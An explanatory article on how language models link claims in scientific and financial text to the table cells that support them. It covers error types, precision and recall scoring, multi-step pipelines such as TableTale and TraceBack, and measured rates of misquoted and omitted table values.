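# Errors When Language Models Link Claims to Tables, and the Checks Used Against Them

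## What it means to link a claim to a table

Scientific papers, company accounts and statistical reports usually present their numbers in tables and their conclusions in sentences. Linking a claim to a table means recording which cells the claim refers to, so that readers can check it against the numbers. Readers have always done this by eye, but software now does it with large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. Given a paragraph and a table, a model can name the cells that match. Models sometimes name the wrong cells, leave out cells that matter, or quote a number that the table does not contain. Telling these errors apart requires an exact definition of a correct link.

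### Why the numbers sit apart from the sentences

Authors deliberately separate claims from the data in tables. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) advises them to put only the most important observations in the text and leave the rest of the data in tables, which present detail concisely and at whatever precision the authors want. It also asks authors to cite every table in the text. But such a citation identifies only the table, which may have a hundred cells, and not the cells that support the claim.

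Readers have to work to find the table cells that support a claim. Kim, Hoque and colleagues, in *Facilitating Document Reading by Linking Text and Tables*, describe how readers split their attention between the text and the table, combine the two mentally, and then struggle to find their place in the text again. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TableTale*, interviewed twelve early-career researchers about the same problem. One found it laborious to match every method in a paragraph to its row. Another couldn't find a percentage from the text in the table and had to calculate it. A third "would not really verify every single data fact". The sample is small, but the interviewers chose people who read many papers full of tables, and if even they skip some checks, casual readers presumably skip more. A link saves readers the search, but they still have to compare the claim with the table.

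### Claims and evidence cells

A claim is a statement in the text that a reader can check against a table. Many sentences about tables can't be checked this way. Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Table-Text Alignment*, annotated claims from computer science papers and repeatedly found sentences that only state what a table lists, and others that depend on phrases like "a large margin", which can't be verified from the table's cells.

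The following invented table serves as the running example. It compares a new model, Ours, with an older one, Baseline.

| | Dev | | Test | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **F1** | **Accuracy** | **F1** | **Accuracy** |
| **Baseline** | 80.0 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 82.5 |
| **Ours** | 83.5 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 84.9 |

The first two columns of numbers are labeled Dev and the last two are labeled Test. Dev is the development set, which researchers use to tune a model, and Test is the data they hold back for the final measurement. F1 and accuracy are two ways of scoring the same predictions, here with a maximum of 100. The claim in the accompanying text is "our model beats the baseline by 4.2 points of F1 on the test set".

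The evidence cells are the cells a reader needs to decide whether a claim is true. For this claim they are 82.2 and 78.0, since 82.2 − 78.0 = 4.2. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls the target the "minimal yet sufficient" set of cells. Dropping 78.0 would make the set insufficient, because checking a difference requires both numbers, and adding 84.9 would make it larger than necessary. *TraceBack* also distinguishes explicit cells, whose values appear word for word in the text, from implicit cells, which the reasoning needs but the text never quotes. Both evidence cells in the running example are implicit, because the only score-like number in the sentence is 4.2, which is not in any cell.

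Conventions differ on whether the set includes header cells. Kim, Hoque and colleagues include them, so they would also link "the baseline" to the cell containing the word "Baseline". In the running example, only the cells with scores count.

The two models' Dev accuracies also differ by 4.2 (86.0 − 81.8), so a calculation can produce the right number from the wrong cells.

### Mentions

A sentence usually refers to a table through mentions, which are the smallest spans of text that point to something in the table. The five mentions in the running claim are "our model", "the baseline", "4.2 points", "F1" and "the test set". A link is a record of which cells a piece of text refers to, whether that text is one mention or a whole sentence.

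To find out what mentions look like in practice, Wang and colleagues collected 132 paragraph-table pairs from 59 computer science papers and found 1,388 mentions, about 10.5 per pair. They sorted the mentions into the types below. The examples come from the running claim where it contains a mention of that type.

| Type of mention | Share | Example | How it leads to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 68.7% | | |
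| – named | 51.4% | "F1" | semantic |
| – referential | 13.8% | "our model" | semantic |
| – inferred | 3.5% | "the strongest baseline" | semantic and numeric |
| Value | 30.8% | | |
| – raw | 17.4% | "82.2" | numeric |
| – derived | 13.4% | "4.2 points" | numeric |
| Structural | 0.4% | "the first row" | structural |

Semantic linking uses meaning. A reader connects "our model" with the row Ours because both refer to the writers' own model, and connects "the test set" with Test because the words match. Numeric linking uses values, which the reader may look up, compare, or do arithmetic on. An inferred entity, such as the strongest baseline, needs both kinds because identifying it requires comparing scores. Structural linking uses position in the layout, regardless of what the cells contain. It is very rare, accounting for about six of the 1,388 mentions.

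Named entities and raw values make up 68.8% of the mentions, and the table usually contains the same words or number, perhaps after rounding. Linking the remaining third or so requires context, inference or calculation. That share understates the difficulty of linking whole claims, because one hard mention makes a whole claim hard, and the hard mention is often the claim's main point. In the running claim, four of the five mentions can be matched to headers fairly simply. The fifth, "4.2 points", is what the claim asserts, and linking it to the table requires subtracting one cell from another.

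The percentages may not hold for other papers, and they might well differ for financial or medical documents. The papers studied had won best-paper awards or been selected in similar ways, so their writing is probably clearer than average, and the collection method favoured paragraphs that explicitly name a table.

A list of cells does not fully describe a derived value, which also depends on the calculation. In *HiTab* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of statistical tables and the sentences analysts wrote about them, annotators recorded the calculation as a spreadsheet formula. One sentence describes the share of doctoral students supported by research assistantships as "10 points higher" than the share supported by teaching assistantships. The annotators linked this phrase to the formula G23−G24. The two cells hold 37.3 and 27.7, so the exact difference is 9.6, which the analyst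 rounded to 10. For the running claim, the formula is 82.2 − 78.0, which gives 4.2. The word "points" identifies this as a simple difference, whereas the relative improvement would be 4.2 / 78.0, or about 5.4%.

### From the whole table to a single cell

Wang and colleagues distinguish several levels of detail for links. The text can be a paragraph, sentence or mention, and it can link to a full table, region, row, column or cell. A paragraph that discusses the experiment links to the whole table in the running example. "Our model" links to a row, and "the test set" links to a region two columns wide. "F1" by itself fits two columns, one under Dev and one under Test, so a reader must combine it with "the test set" to identify a single column. The two model names then identify the two cells in that column.

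Linking each mention in a claim to its own cells records which cell supports which mention. This information is lost when a system returns only a set of cells for the whole claim. Anvekar and colleagues give the example of an answer that names wind power and gives its efficiency as 30% to 45%. If a system returns only the set of two supporting cells, an evaluator cannot tell whether it matched the name and the range to the correct cells or swapped them. The running claim has the same problem. The set {82.2, 78.0} does not record which score belongs to "our model", and if a system swaps them, our model loses by 4.2 points.

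### Header paths and serialization

A cell gets its meaning from its headers, and in a table with nested headers one label is not enough. The chain of headers from outermost to innermost is the header path. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) define it formally in *Cost-Effective Numerical QA over Semi-Structured Table*, writing h₁ ▷ h₂ when the layout shows header h₂ nested under header h₁. A hierarchical column header is the longest possible sequence (h₁, …, h_L) in which each header is nested under the one before, and it identifies a column. Rows work the same way, and a header without any nesting is a sequence of length one. In their example, the label "Year Ended May 31" needs the path (2016, Year Ended May 31) to show which year it means.

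In the running table, 82.2 has the column path (Test, F1) and the row path (Ours). Its neighbour 83.5 differs only in the outer column header, which is Dev instead of Test. Real tables often have nested headers for both columns and rows. In *HiTab*, one cell containing 66.6 has two column headers, "Master's" and "Percent", and two row headers, "All full-time" and "Self-support".

A person sees header paths in the layout. A language model that receives a table as text does not have the layout, because its input is a single sequence. Somebody has to write the two-dimensional table out as a line of text first, which is serialization. Common formats include Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, the last of which separates values with commas. In CSV the running table becomes:

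```
,Dev,,Test,
,F1,Accuracy,F1,Accuracy
Baseline,80.0,81.8,78.0,82.5
Ours,83.5,86.0,82.2,84.9
```

An empty field follows Dev. The format doesn't show whether Dev also covers that field or the second column has no outer header, so the model has to guess. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) compared the common formats on this point in *LTEM*. HTML and LaTeX can merge cells and nest headers, whereas CSV and ordinary Markdown can't. In HTML, for example, a short attribute makes Dev span two columns. But HTML and LaTeX also make the text longer and harder to parse.

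The same cells can also be written in a different order. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) compare the two natural orders in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*. Writing the table row by row, as above, keeps the four scores for Ours together but puts them some distance from their headers. Writing it column by column puts each header next to its values but scatters each model's scores.

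### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose a model links the running claim to the whole Test block (78.0, 82.5, 82.2 and 84.9). This is a false-positive link, one that includes cells the text does not refer to, in this case the two accuracy scores. If the model returns only 82.2, the result is a false-negative link, because it leaves out the baseline's 78.0, which the text does refer to. A single link can have both faults. If the model matches "our model" to the row Ours and stops, it returns 83.5, 86.0, 82.2 and 84.9, three of which are irrelevant, and it misses the baseline's 78.0.

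These two errors concern the choice of cells, but models also make errors in what they state about the cells. A misreading takes a real value from the wrong row, column or header, or overlooks one. A model that reports "our model scores 83.5 F1 on the test set" has misread the table, because 83.5 is the right model's F1 score but appears under Dev. Subtracting 78.0 from it then gives a gain of 5.5 points, which might lead the model to reject a true claim. A hallucination states something that nothing in the table supports. "The baseline scores 79.4 F1 on the test set" is a hallucination, since 79.4 is in no cell and no sensible calculation produces it. The value 4.2 is also in no cell, but it is not a hallucination because it can be calculated from two cells. A link can be a hallucination too, for example if a model links a remark about training time to the cell 84.9.

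*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) groups wrong values, confused columns and fabricated content under "incorrect citation". This is reasonable for counting errors, but the differences matter for catching them. A program that searches the table for every quoted number will flag 79.4 because it is missing, but will accept 83.5 because it is in the table.

Some evidence suggests that misreadings are the more common of the two errors. Ma and colleagues had three small language models look up one value in a table of 256 cells. Between 95.3% and 100% of the models' responses contained a value from the table, and most of the wrong answers were values from the wrong cell. But the tables held random strings and the task needed no arithmetic, so the proportions could differ for larger models working on real papers.

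### Precision and recall

Researchers score a link by comparing two sets: A, the cells the system chose, and G, the cells in the correct link, which human annotators have usually fixed beforehand. Precision is the share of the chosen cells that are right, and recall is the share of the right cells that the system chose:

precision = |A ∩ G| / |A|

recall = |A ∩ G| / |G|

The link that covers the whole row Ours has four cells, one of which, 82.2, is among the two evidence cells. Its precision is therefore 1/4 and its recall is 1/2. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), combines the two into one number, here 1/3.

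| Link for the running claim | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 82.2, 78.0 (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| 78.0, 82.5, 82.2, 84.9 (false-positive) | 1/2 | 1 |
| 82.2 (false-negative) | 1 | 1/2 |
| 83.5, 86.0, 82.2, 84.9 (both) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 86.0, 81.8 (both) | 0 | 0 |

The last link scores zero on both measures although its two cells differ by exactly 4.2.

Anvekar and colleagues compute the same measures for rows and columns, which helps locate errors. The last link in the table includes both correct rows and no others, so its row precision and row recall are 1. Its column scores are 0, which means the error is entirely in the headers.

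All of this assumes that G is correct, but annotators do not always agree on it. Ho, Kumar and colleagues had a second person redo the cell selection for 137 claims. Measured against the first person's selections, the second person's had 75.2% precision and 89.1% recall, which suggests that the second person tended to mark extra cells. Labels in older benchmarks can be worse. Anvekar and colleagues inspected 500 examples from each of two widely used datasets and found errors in the cell labels of 21.7% and 55.3%. In the example they print, the labels include cells that merely share a year with the relevant ones. A system that selected exactly the necessary cells would lose recall on such an example.

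### Linking a claim and judging it

Deciding which cells a claim refers to is a separate task from deciding whether the claim is true. Changing the baseline's test F1 from 78.0 to 79.0 makes the claim false, because the difference is now 3.2, but the correct link still consists of the same two cells. A system can also link the original claim to the Dev accuracy scores, obtain 4.2, and correctly call the claim true, even though the link is useless to a reader.

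Much research measures only whether a system's verdict is correct. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which each system received a claim from a published paper and a table or figure, and answered whether the evidence supported the claim. The organisers' annotators made the unsupported cases by editing the evidence, much as in the change from 78.0 to 79.0. A system earned credit for a claim only if it judged both the original and the edited version correctly. Among systems that judged each version separately, the best did so for 73.8% of the claims. Because the answers did not include any cells, this result does not show how often a correct verdict was based on the right ones.

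Other systems separate the two tasks by design. In *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, one stage splits a claim into parts that a table could confirm, under the instruction "Do not decide the final label". The next stage links each part to a row name, a column name, a cell value or an arithmetic expression. A person can then inspect the link whatever the verdict. The link would also be useful where no verdict is possible. For example, "Our model is far better than the baseline on test F1" refers to 82.2 and 78.0 as clearly as the original claim does, but readers have to decide for themselves whether 4.2 points amount to "far better".

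## How a model builds the links, and where errors enter

Systems that link claims to tables usually work in steps, and each step treats the previous step's output as correct. A well-documented example is TableTale, the reading tool that Wang and colleagues built after their interviews. It takes a paper as a PDF, computes all the links in advance, and highlights the linked table cells when the reader hovers over a sentence. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, makes the links in three stages, guided by a few worked examples. Conventional software handles everything before and after.

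Wang and colleagues demonstrate the process on a sentence by Yang, Luo and Han (2024), in *Multimodal Commonsense Knowledge Distillation for Visual Question Answering*. The sentence reports that a new training method raised the average scores of two baselines, MLP and Transformer, by 11.21% and 8.44%. These are the first four of the table's ten rows, with the labels for the new method reworded:

| Model | NAT | SOC | LAN | AVG |
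|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 41.21 | 42.33 | 34.11 | 42.71 |
| MLP with the new method | 54.38 | 49.23 | 39.28 | 53.92 |
| Transformer | 48.44 | 47.15 | 42.72 | 48.35 |
| Transformer with the new method | 57.74 | 55.35 | 48.46 | 56.79 |

The first three columns hold scores for natural, social and language science questions, and AVG is their average. The 11.21 is the difference in points between 53.92 and 42.71, although the sentence calls it a percentage increase. The relative increase would be about 26%. The 42.71 may be a misprint, because it is higher than all three subject scores in its row, and their average shouldn't be. It is still the right cell to link, and a reader who follows the link may notice the discrepancy.

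### Parsing the PDF

A commercial parser called TextIn first separates the PDF into text and tables. TableTale stores each table as HTML and gives every cell an identifier, such as r1c3 for row 1, column 3. Identifiers let a model name a cell without counting rows and let a program reject references to cells that don't exist.

Wang and colleagues report that the parser sometimes gets cell boundaries, merged cells or headers wrong, and that these mistakes can carry over into the links. The language model works from the parsed table, so it can't correct them by checking the page. For example, if the parser read 42.71 as 42.11, no two scores in the table would differ by 11.21. The model might leave the 11.21 figure unlinked, or it might link it to 42.72, the Transformer's language science score, which is 11.20 below 53.92. In either case, the reader would have no sign that the parser was at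 fault.

### Pairing paragraphs with tables

Most of a paper's text isn't about its tables, so TableTale searches for phrases like "Table 3" or "Tab. 3" and pairs each paragraph that contains one with the table it refers to. When a page break splits a paragraph, TableTale tries to rejoin the pieces.

This approach fails when authors name a table once and then discuss it for several paragraphs. The paragraphs that don't name the table never reach the later steps, so the claims in them get no links.

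Pairing a table with too many paragraphs does less damage than pairing it with too few, because later steps can sometimes remove a wrong pair but can't restore a missing one. For example, if a sentence mentions "Table 3" of an earlier paper, the search will pair it with Table 3 of the current one, but the model may then find nothing in the sentence that fits and return no link.

### Detecting mentions

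TableTale splits each paragraph into sentences and gives the model one sentence and one table at a time. The model lists the expressions that might refer to the table, with the position and type of each. In the example, it finds five: "11.21%", "8.44%", "our proposed framework", "MLP" and "Transformer baselines".

Arguably it should have found a sixth. The sentence refers to gains in the "average score", which identifies the AVG column, but the published list omits those words. This does little harm here, since the model still picks cells from the right column. Missing a number would do more harm, because no later step checks the sentence for missed numbers.

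Mislabeling a mention's type can also cause a missed link. If the model labels "11.21%" as a raw value, the next stage may look for a cell containing 11.21, find none, and leave the mention unlinked. Working sentence by sentence also removes context. If the next sentence began "It also improves on the larger models", the model would not have the earlier text that shows what "it" refers to.

### Resolving mentions to cells

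In the second stage, the model assigns each mention to a cell, row, column or region, using the wording, arithmetic and the table's layout. For example, it links "11.21%" to the cells 42.71 and 53.92, which differ by 11.21.

Arithmetic narrows the options considerably. The full table has 40 scores, which form 780 pairs, and only one pair differs by exactly 11.21. But two pairs differ by exactly 8.44. One is the correct pair, 56.79 and 48.35. The other is 72.33 and 63.89, which is not a meaningful comparison because it sets one system's average against a different system's social science score. To choose correctly, the model has to use the words "Transformer" and "average score" as well as the number. Rounding makes such coincidences more common. If 11.21 had been rounded to 11.2 in the sentence, at least three wrong pairs would have matched.

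If the model can't match a mention to anything in the table, it discards the mention. This removes some false detections, but it also removes real mentions that the model failed to match, which become false-negative links. The model keeps a mention that it matches to the wrong cells, because the only test is whether it found a match.

### Merging and displaying the links

In the third stage, the model merges the links for a sentence's mentions into larger highlights, so the five links in the example become two regions. Wang and colleagues favoured clean shapes over exact detail, which can add cells that the claim doesn't need. In the running example from the previous section, "our model" and "the baseline" each point to a full row. Joining the two rows would highlight all eight scores when the claim needs only two, for a precision of 1/4. Readers can still click on the sentence to see the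 link for each mention.

The software then draws the highlights at the positions that the parser recorded, so a misplaced cell boundary can put the highlight for a correct link over the wrong number. TableTale stores the finished links and reuses them whenever somebody reopens the paper, so a wrong link stays wrong until somebody recomputes it. Wang and colleagues recommend having a person or software check the links before they are displayed.

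### Measured error rates

Wang and colleagues tested detection and resolution on 25 of their hand-annotated paragraph-table pairs. Detection had a precision of 82.3%, so more than one in six of the expressions it returned were not real mentions. Its recall was 86.3%, so it missed about one in seven real mentions. The F1 was 84.3%. The model then resolved 75.4% of detected mentions correctly.

The two tests differ in strictness. A detected mention counted as correct if the characters it shared with the annotated mention made up at least half of all the characters the two covered together. For the running claim, a model that returned "F1 on the test set" as one mention would get credit for finding "the test set" (12 of 18 characters), although it had merged two mentions.

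A link counted as resolved only if it covered exactly the same area of the table as the annotators' link. If the annotators linked "MLP" to its whole row and the model linked it to the cell containing the name, the model got no credit, although a reader would find the right row either way. Some of the failures in the 24.6% are therefore probably harmless, but the published figure does not separate them from links to the wrong row.

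Resolution accuracy fell as tables grew, partly because larger tables more often have nested headers. Detection was about equally good at all table sizes. The first column of figures below gives the measured resolution accuracy, and the other two are calculated from it.

| Table size (rows × columns) | Resolved | Found and resolved | All five in a sentence resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (up to 48 cells) | 87.9% | 76% | 52% |
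| Standard (48 to 90 cells) | 73.1% | 63% | 21% |
| Complex (over 90 cells) | 62.0% | 54% | 9% |
| All | 75.4% | 65% | 24% |

### How errors compound

A mention gets a correct link only if the model both finds it and resolves it. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.863 × 0.754 ≈ 0.65, so about 65% of real mentions get a correct link. For a sentence with five mentions, such as the example, if errors are independent and the model has found all five, the chance of resolving them all is 0.754⁵ ≈ 24%. The chance of both finding and resolving all five is about 12%.

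The 65% is fairly reliable. The 75.4% seems most likely to cover only real mentions that the detection stage found, in which case the 65% requires no assumption of independence. If Wang and colleagues instead gave the model the annotators' mentions to resolve, the true share is probably somewhat above 65%, because the mentions the model would have missed are probably also harder to resolve.

The 24% is much less certain, because the mentions in a sentence share a table and often a subject. A model that confuses the MLP row with another row will probably get "11.21%" wrong as well. Errors then cluster in fewer sentences, so more sentences are fully correct. In the extreme case, where every sentence is either all right or all wrong, about 75% would be fully correct.

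Differences in difficulty between mentions lower the figure, because one hard mention can be enough to make a sentence wrong. Suppose the model resolves each of four easy mentions 85% of the time and a derived value only 37% of the time. The average is still 75.4%, but even if errors are independent, all five are correct only 19% of the time. The true figure could therefore be above or below 24%, though clustering probably has the stronger effect.

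The small sample adds further uncertainty. The 25 pairs contain roughly 260 mentions, at an average of 10.5 per pair. If those mentions were independent, the margin of error would be between 5 and 6 points on the 75.4%, and about 11 points for the complex tables alone. Errors tend to cluster within a table, so the real margins are wider. The 26-point gap between simple and complex tables is probably real, but the 11-point gap between standard and complex tables might be due to chance.

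Wang and colleagues did not measure parsing, paragraph matching or merging. The 25 pairs came from a collection people had already screened, so a paragraph the search missed could not be counted as an error. The share of mentions linked correctly across a whole paper is therefore probably below 65%.

### The rule-based pipeline of 2018

Kim and colleagues built an earlier pipeline in 2018 from hand-written rules and older language tools. It first classifies each table cell as a title, header or data cell, and identifies the kind of value it holds. It then matches the sentence to cells using words that appear in only one cell, whole phrases, phrases with similar meanings, and numbers, allowing for rounding. For example, it can match "talking about topics" to a row labelled "Discuss issues". Finally, it uses rules about the table's layout to correct the matches.

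One of these rules adds the data cells where the matched rows and columns cross, and another removes matched data cells that lie elsewhere. If a sentence says that 13% of men owned a music player and several cells contain 13, the rules keep the one in the right row and column. The older pipeline therefore has a later step that can undo a wrong match, which TableTale lacks.

The rules are fast, taking about a quarter of a second per sentence and table, but they are brittle. The program ignores common words such as "do", "not", "need" and "it", so it can't match any sentence to a row labelled "Don't need it". It linked a sentence about people's home computers to a row about fixing computer problems because the two shared one word. It also does no arithmetic. When a sentence contains a number that is not in the table, one rule removes the matched headers, on the assumption that the sentence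 is about something else. The "4.2 points" in the running claim would trigger that rule.

On 330 sentence-table pairs, the pipeline found exactly the right cells for 48.8%. It only missed cells in 30.5%, only included extra cells in 11.2%, and did both in 9.5%. For one of the three sets of documents, Kim and colleagues could compare the pipeline with the combined answers of several crowd workers, who got 71.2% exactly right. The workers did better mainly because they missed fewer cells. They included extra cells 20.2% of the time, close to the pipeline's overall rate of 20.7%.

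The 48.8% and 75.4% figures measure different things, so the difference between them can't be read as progress from rules to language models. Kim and colleagues scored the complete set of cells for a sentence, so a single missing cell made the link wrong. Wang and colleagues scored one mention at a time. Converting the newer figure to whole sentences gives the rough 12% above, which would make the 2018 pipeline look four times better. That is just as misleading, because an error on one mention need not change the combined set of cells. The documents differ too. Kim and colleagues used mostly news articles and opinion research reports, and included sentences that refer to no cells. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same sentences.

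### Results from 2026

Even if errors compound across steps, linking in several steps can be more accurate than asking for all the cells in a single prompt. Anvekar and colleagues compared the two approaches using GPT-4o on a set of Wikipedia tables. A single prompt with a few examples had a cell precision of 14.5% and a recall of 10.1%, while their multi-step system, TraceBack, reached 74.2% and 67.1%. TraceBack first selects the relevant columns and rows, then splits the question into smaller ones, links each of those to cells, and combines the results. The task is slightly different from linking a claim, because the system starts from a question and its answer.

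TraceBack also shows how much an early step can affect the final links. When Anvekar and colleagues removed the step that selects columns and rows, cell precision on tables from airlines' annual reports rose from 52.4% to 86.3%, while recall fell only from 95.2% to 93.1%. With the step included, row precision was 96.7% but column precision was 54.1%, so most of the extra cells came from extra columns. On a second set of Wikipedia tables, the same step raised precision from 72.9% to 89.8%. Developers would therefore have to test the step on the kind of table their system will handle.

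Small open models do much worse than GPT-4o does with a good pipeline. *ViTaB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested models with about 4 billion parameters by giving them the correct answer and asking only for the supporting cells. The models averaged 25.6% accuracy on Markdown tables.

There is little evidence on newer large models, partly because some benchmarks don't score which cell a model chooses. *LitTraceQA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores table evidence by page and table number, so a system can choose the wrong cell and still get full marks for its evidence.

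In *From Table to Cell*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared, cell by cell, a language model's and human annotators' judgments of which cells a question depends on. The two agreed on 93.0% of 76,157 cells. Most cells in a table are irrelevant to any one question, so calling nearly everything irrelevant would also produce high agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 78% of the cells.

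## Misquoted and omitted values, and critic models that detect them

A model can find the right table and row and still copy the wrong number, such as the Dev score instead of the Test score in the running example. Yang and colleagues measured how often nine language models make such mistakes when they answer questions or check claims about tables. They also tested whether critics, which are models that check another model's output for errors, could reduce these mistakes.

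### Incorrect citations and omissions

A model makes a data referencing error when it fails to locate and cite table content correctly. An incorrect citation, one of the two types Yang and colleagues distinguish, is a value or label in the response that doesn't match the table because the model changed it, took it from the wrong row or column, or made it up. In their example, a table lists a performer's awards by year, organization and award, and the model had to find the next award after 2008. It found the right row, for 2010, but answered with the organization, "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)", instead of the award, "Best Supporting Actress".

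Omitted information is an error in which the response leaves out part of what it should cover completely, such as every row or every team with more than five wins. In one example, a model was asked how many festivals took place in October. It went through the rows in order but skipped Toronto After Dark on 23 October, going from a festival on 17 and 20 October to one on 11 November. Omissions are hard to spot because every value in the response may be correct.

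Data referencing errors don't include mistakes in arithmetic or logic, such as subtracting 78.0 from 82.2 incorrectly after quoting both values correctly.

### The judge

Yang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a judge to find the errors. Reasoning models write long responses and often stop to reconsider, so the researchers split each response wherever "Wait" appeared and had the judge assess one segment at a time. The judge checks that each quoted value exists in the table and belongs to the row and column the response assigns it to. It then checks that no values are missing from lists that should be complete.

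The judge also receives the correct answer to the question, because without it even a strong model can accept a faulty response's mistake. One table of Olympic medals gives the Soviet Union "\*7\*" gold medals and 3 silver. A model answering a question about silver medals wrote that the Soviet Union had 7 silver. Sonnet 3.7 accepted this as a reasonable reading of the asterisks when it judged the response without the correct answer. When given the correct answer, Sweden, it noticed that the 7 came from the gold column.

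Three PhD-level annotators reviewed 100 of the judgments and found 92.67% of them correct on average. The sample came from a set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged segments, and the study does not report whether the mistakes were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. If the judge flagged errors in 14% of responses, and each response counted as one segment, the true rate would be about 12% with only false alarms and about 27% with only misses. The published rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than as exact values.

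### How often the errors occur

The study uses three measures. T is the set of all responses, D is those with at least one data referencing error (DRE), C is those with a correct final answer, and W is those with a wrong one.

DRE rate = |D| / |T|

Correct-in-DRE ratio = |C ∩ D| / |D|

DRE-in-Incorrect ratio = |W ∩ D| / |W|

Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model that Alibaba released in 2025, made data referencing errors (DREs) in 14.04% of its responses on WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables. Of the responses with a DRE, 46.89% still reached the right answer (the Correct-in-DRE ratio). DREs appeared in 32.63% of the responses with wrong answers (the DRE-in-Incorrect ratio), though they didn't necessarily cause the wrong answers.

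The table below gives results for several models and datasets. FinQA has questions about company accounts, SciTab has claims about tables in scientific papers, and TableBench mixes several kinds of question. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the accuracy of responses without an error.

| Model and dataset | DRE rate | Correct, with an error | Correct, without an error |
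|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WikiTableQuestions | 14.04% | 46.89% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, TableBench | 10.55% | 13.43% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 33.57% | 56.88% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B, SciTab | 14.06% | 65.57% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-20b, WikiTableQuestions | 5.71% | 38.31% | 81% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, WikiTableQuestions | 46.04% | 26.90% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WikiTableQuestions | 46.48% | 30.66% | 77% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors. The rate on WikiTableQuestions fell from 35.52% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16.18% at 4 billion and 14.04% at 8 billion. Size explains much less across families. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the highest rate, although it uses 17 billion parameters at a time and has about 109 billion in total, more than the 1.7 to 20 billion Yang and colleagues give as the range for their models. Scout was one of the few models tested that don't reason at length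 before answering, and the researchers ran it compressed to four bits per parameter, which may have made it less accurate.

The format of the table had some effect. Qwen3-8B's rate was 14.04% with JSON, 14.34% with Markdown and 17.54% with CSV.

### Why a misquote can leave the verdict unchanged

On SciTab, 65.57% of the flawed responses still gave the right verdict. One reason is that the verdict can only be true or false, so a random guess is right half the time. Another is that many claims are comparisons, and a wrong number often doesn't change the result of a comparison.

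In Yang and colleagues' example, the claim is that a new way of scoring translations beats the older ones for every pair of languages. For Turkish to English, Qwen3-8B quoted an older method's score as 0.704, when the table has 0.714. The new method scored 0.763, so it wins either way. The same passage also gives 0.744 for a variant of the new method that scored 0.762, an error the researchers don't mention. Both wrong values appear in the next column, for Chinese to English, so the model seems to have read one column too far to the right.

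The true-or-false format can't be the whole explanation, because 56.88% of the flawed FinQA responses also reached the correct answer, and FinQA answers are mostly numbers. A reasoning model may misquote a value and then not use it.

Together, the SciTab figures imply that about one in eight correct verdicts came with a misquote or an omission. The real share may be higher. The correct answer helps the judge most when the model's answer is wrong, so the judge probably misses more errors in responses that reach the correct verdict. A test that scores only verdicts can't detect these errors, or correct verdicts that rest on the wrong evidence cells.

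### Why the errors happen

Telling the model to be careful helps little. Yang and colleagues added an instruction to use only the table, to omit, miscite or fabricate nothing, and to match all quoted values exactly. Qwen3-8B's rate of these errors on WikiTableQuestions fell only from 14.04% to 12.50%, and its accuracy barely changed.

Training a model to answer table questions doesn't necessarily lower its DRE rate. Table-R1-Zero-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on table tasks with rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy on WikiTableQuestions was 76.10%, against 43.32% for the original, but its DRE rate was slightly higher, at 19.29% against 17.56%. Longer responses might explain part of the increase, since a response counts as flawed if it contains at least one error, and a longer response has more chances to contain one.

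Models also tend to repeat their first error. In one example, Qwen3-8B had to count the first places in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed only 19 rows and counted 16 first places instead of 17. It then rechecked several times, sometimes numbering the rows from 1 and sometimes from 0, and got 16 every time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model relied more on its own earlier text than on the table.

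The missing row is one of seven consecutive first places, of which the model listed six. This fits a broader weakness in copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce long strings made up of two symbols, and to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python code. All three often failed, and accuracy on longer inputs was often well below 50%. They also repeated a short block of symbols up to a length of 1,000 and then changed some symbols at random. The models copied the string correctly less often when more of the exact repetition remained.

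A model can copy a list by keeping track of its position, or by finding the place in the input that matches what it has just written and continuing from there. Matching is easier to learn, but it fails when the same sequence occurs in several places. Wen and colleagues found signs of both methods inside a small model trained to copy. Tables often contain repeated values and similar rows, so this failure could well cause both skipped rows and values copied from a neighbouring row. But the evidence for tables is indirect, since the strings in these tests were deliberately repetitive and most were much longer than a 20-row table.

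*Copying Under Repetition* (2026) also reports that frontier models that copied random strings accurately failed on repetitive ones. Given a single character repeated 300 times, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many characters, sometimes too few, and once none.

Another possible cause is weak attention to the table. Attention determines how much each earlier part of the text influences the next word. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues increased a model's attention to the table just before it quoted a value, and it made fewer errors. They did not test this at scale. *TaTToo* (Zou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model worked with table content it had retrieved several steps earlier, it attended mostly to its most recent steps and very little to the retrieval step. That would help explain why a recheck repeats the original error. Kwok and colleagues used a related idea to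 build a small verifier that scores each step by how much of the model's attention to the table falls on the cells the step needs.

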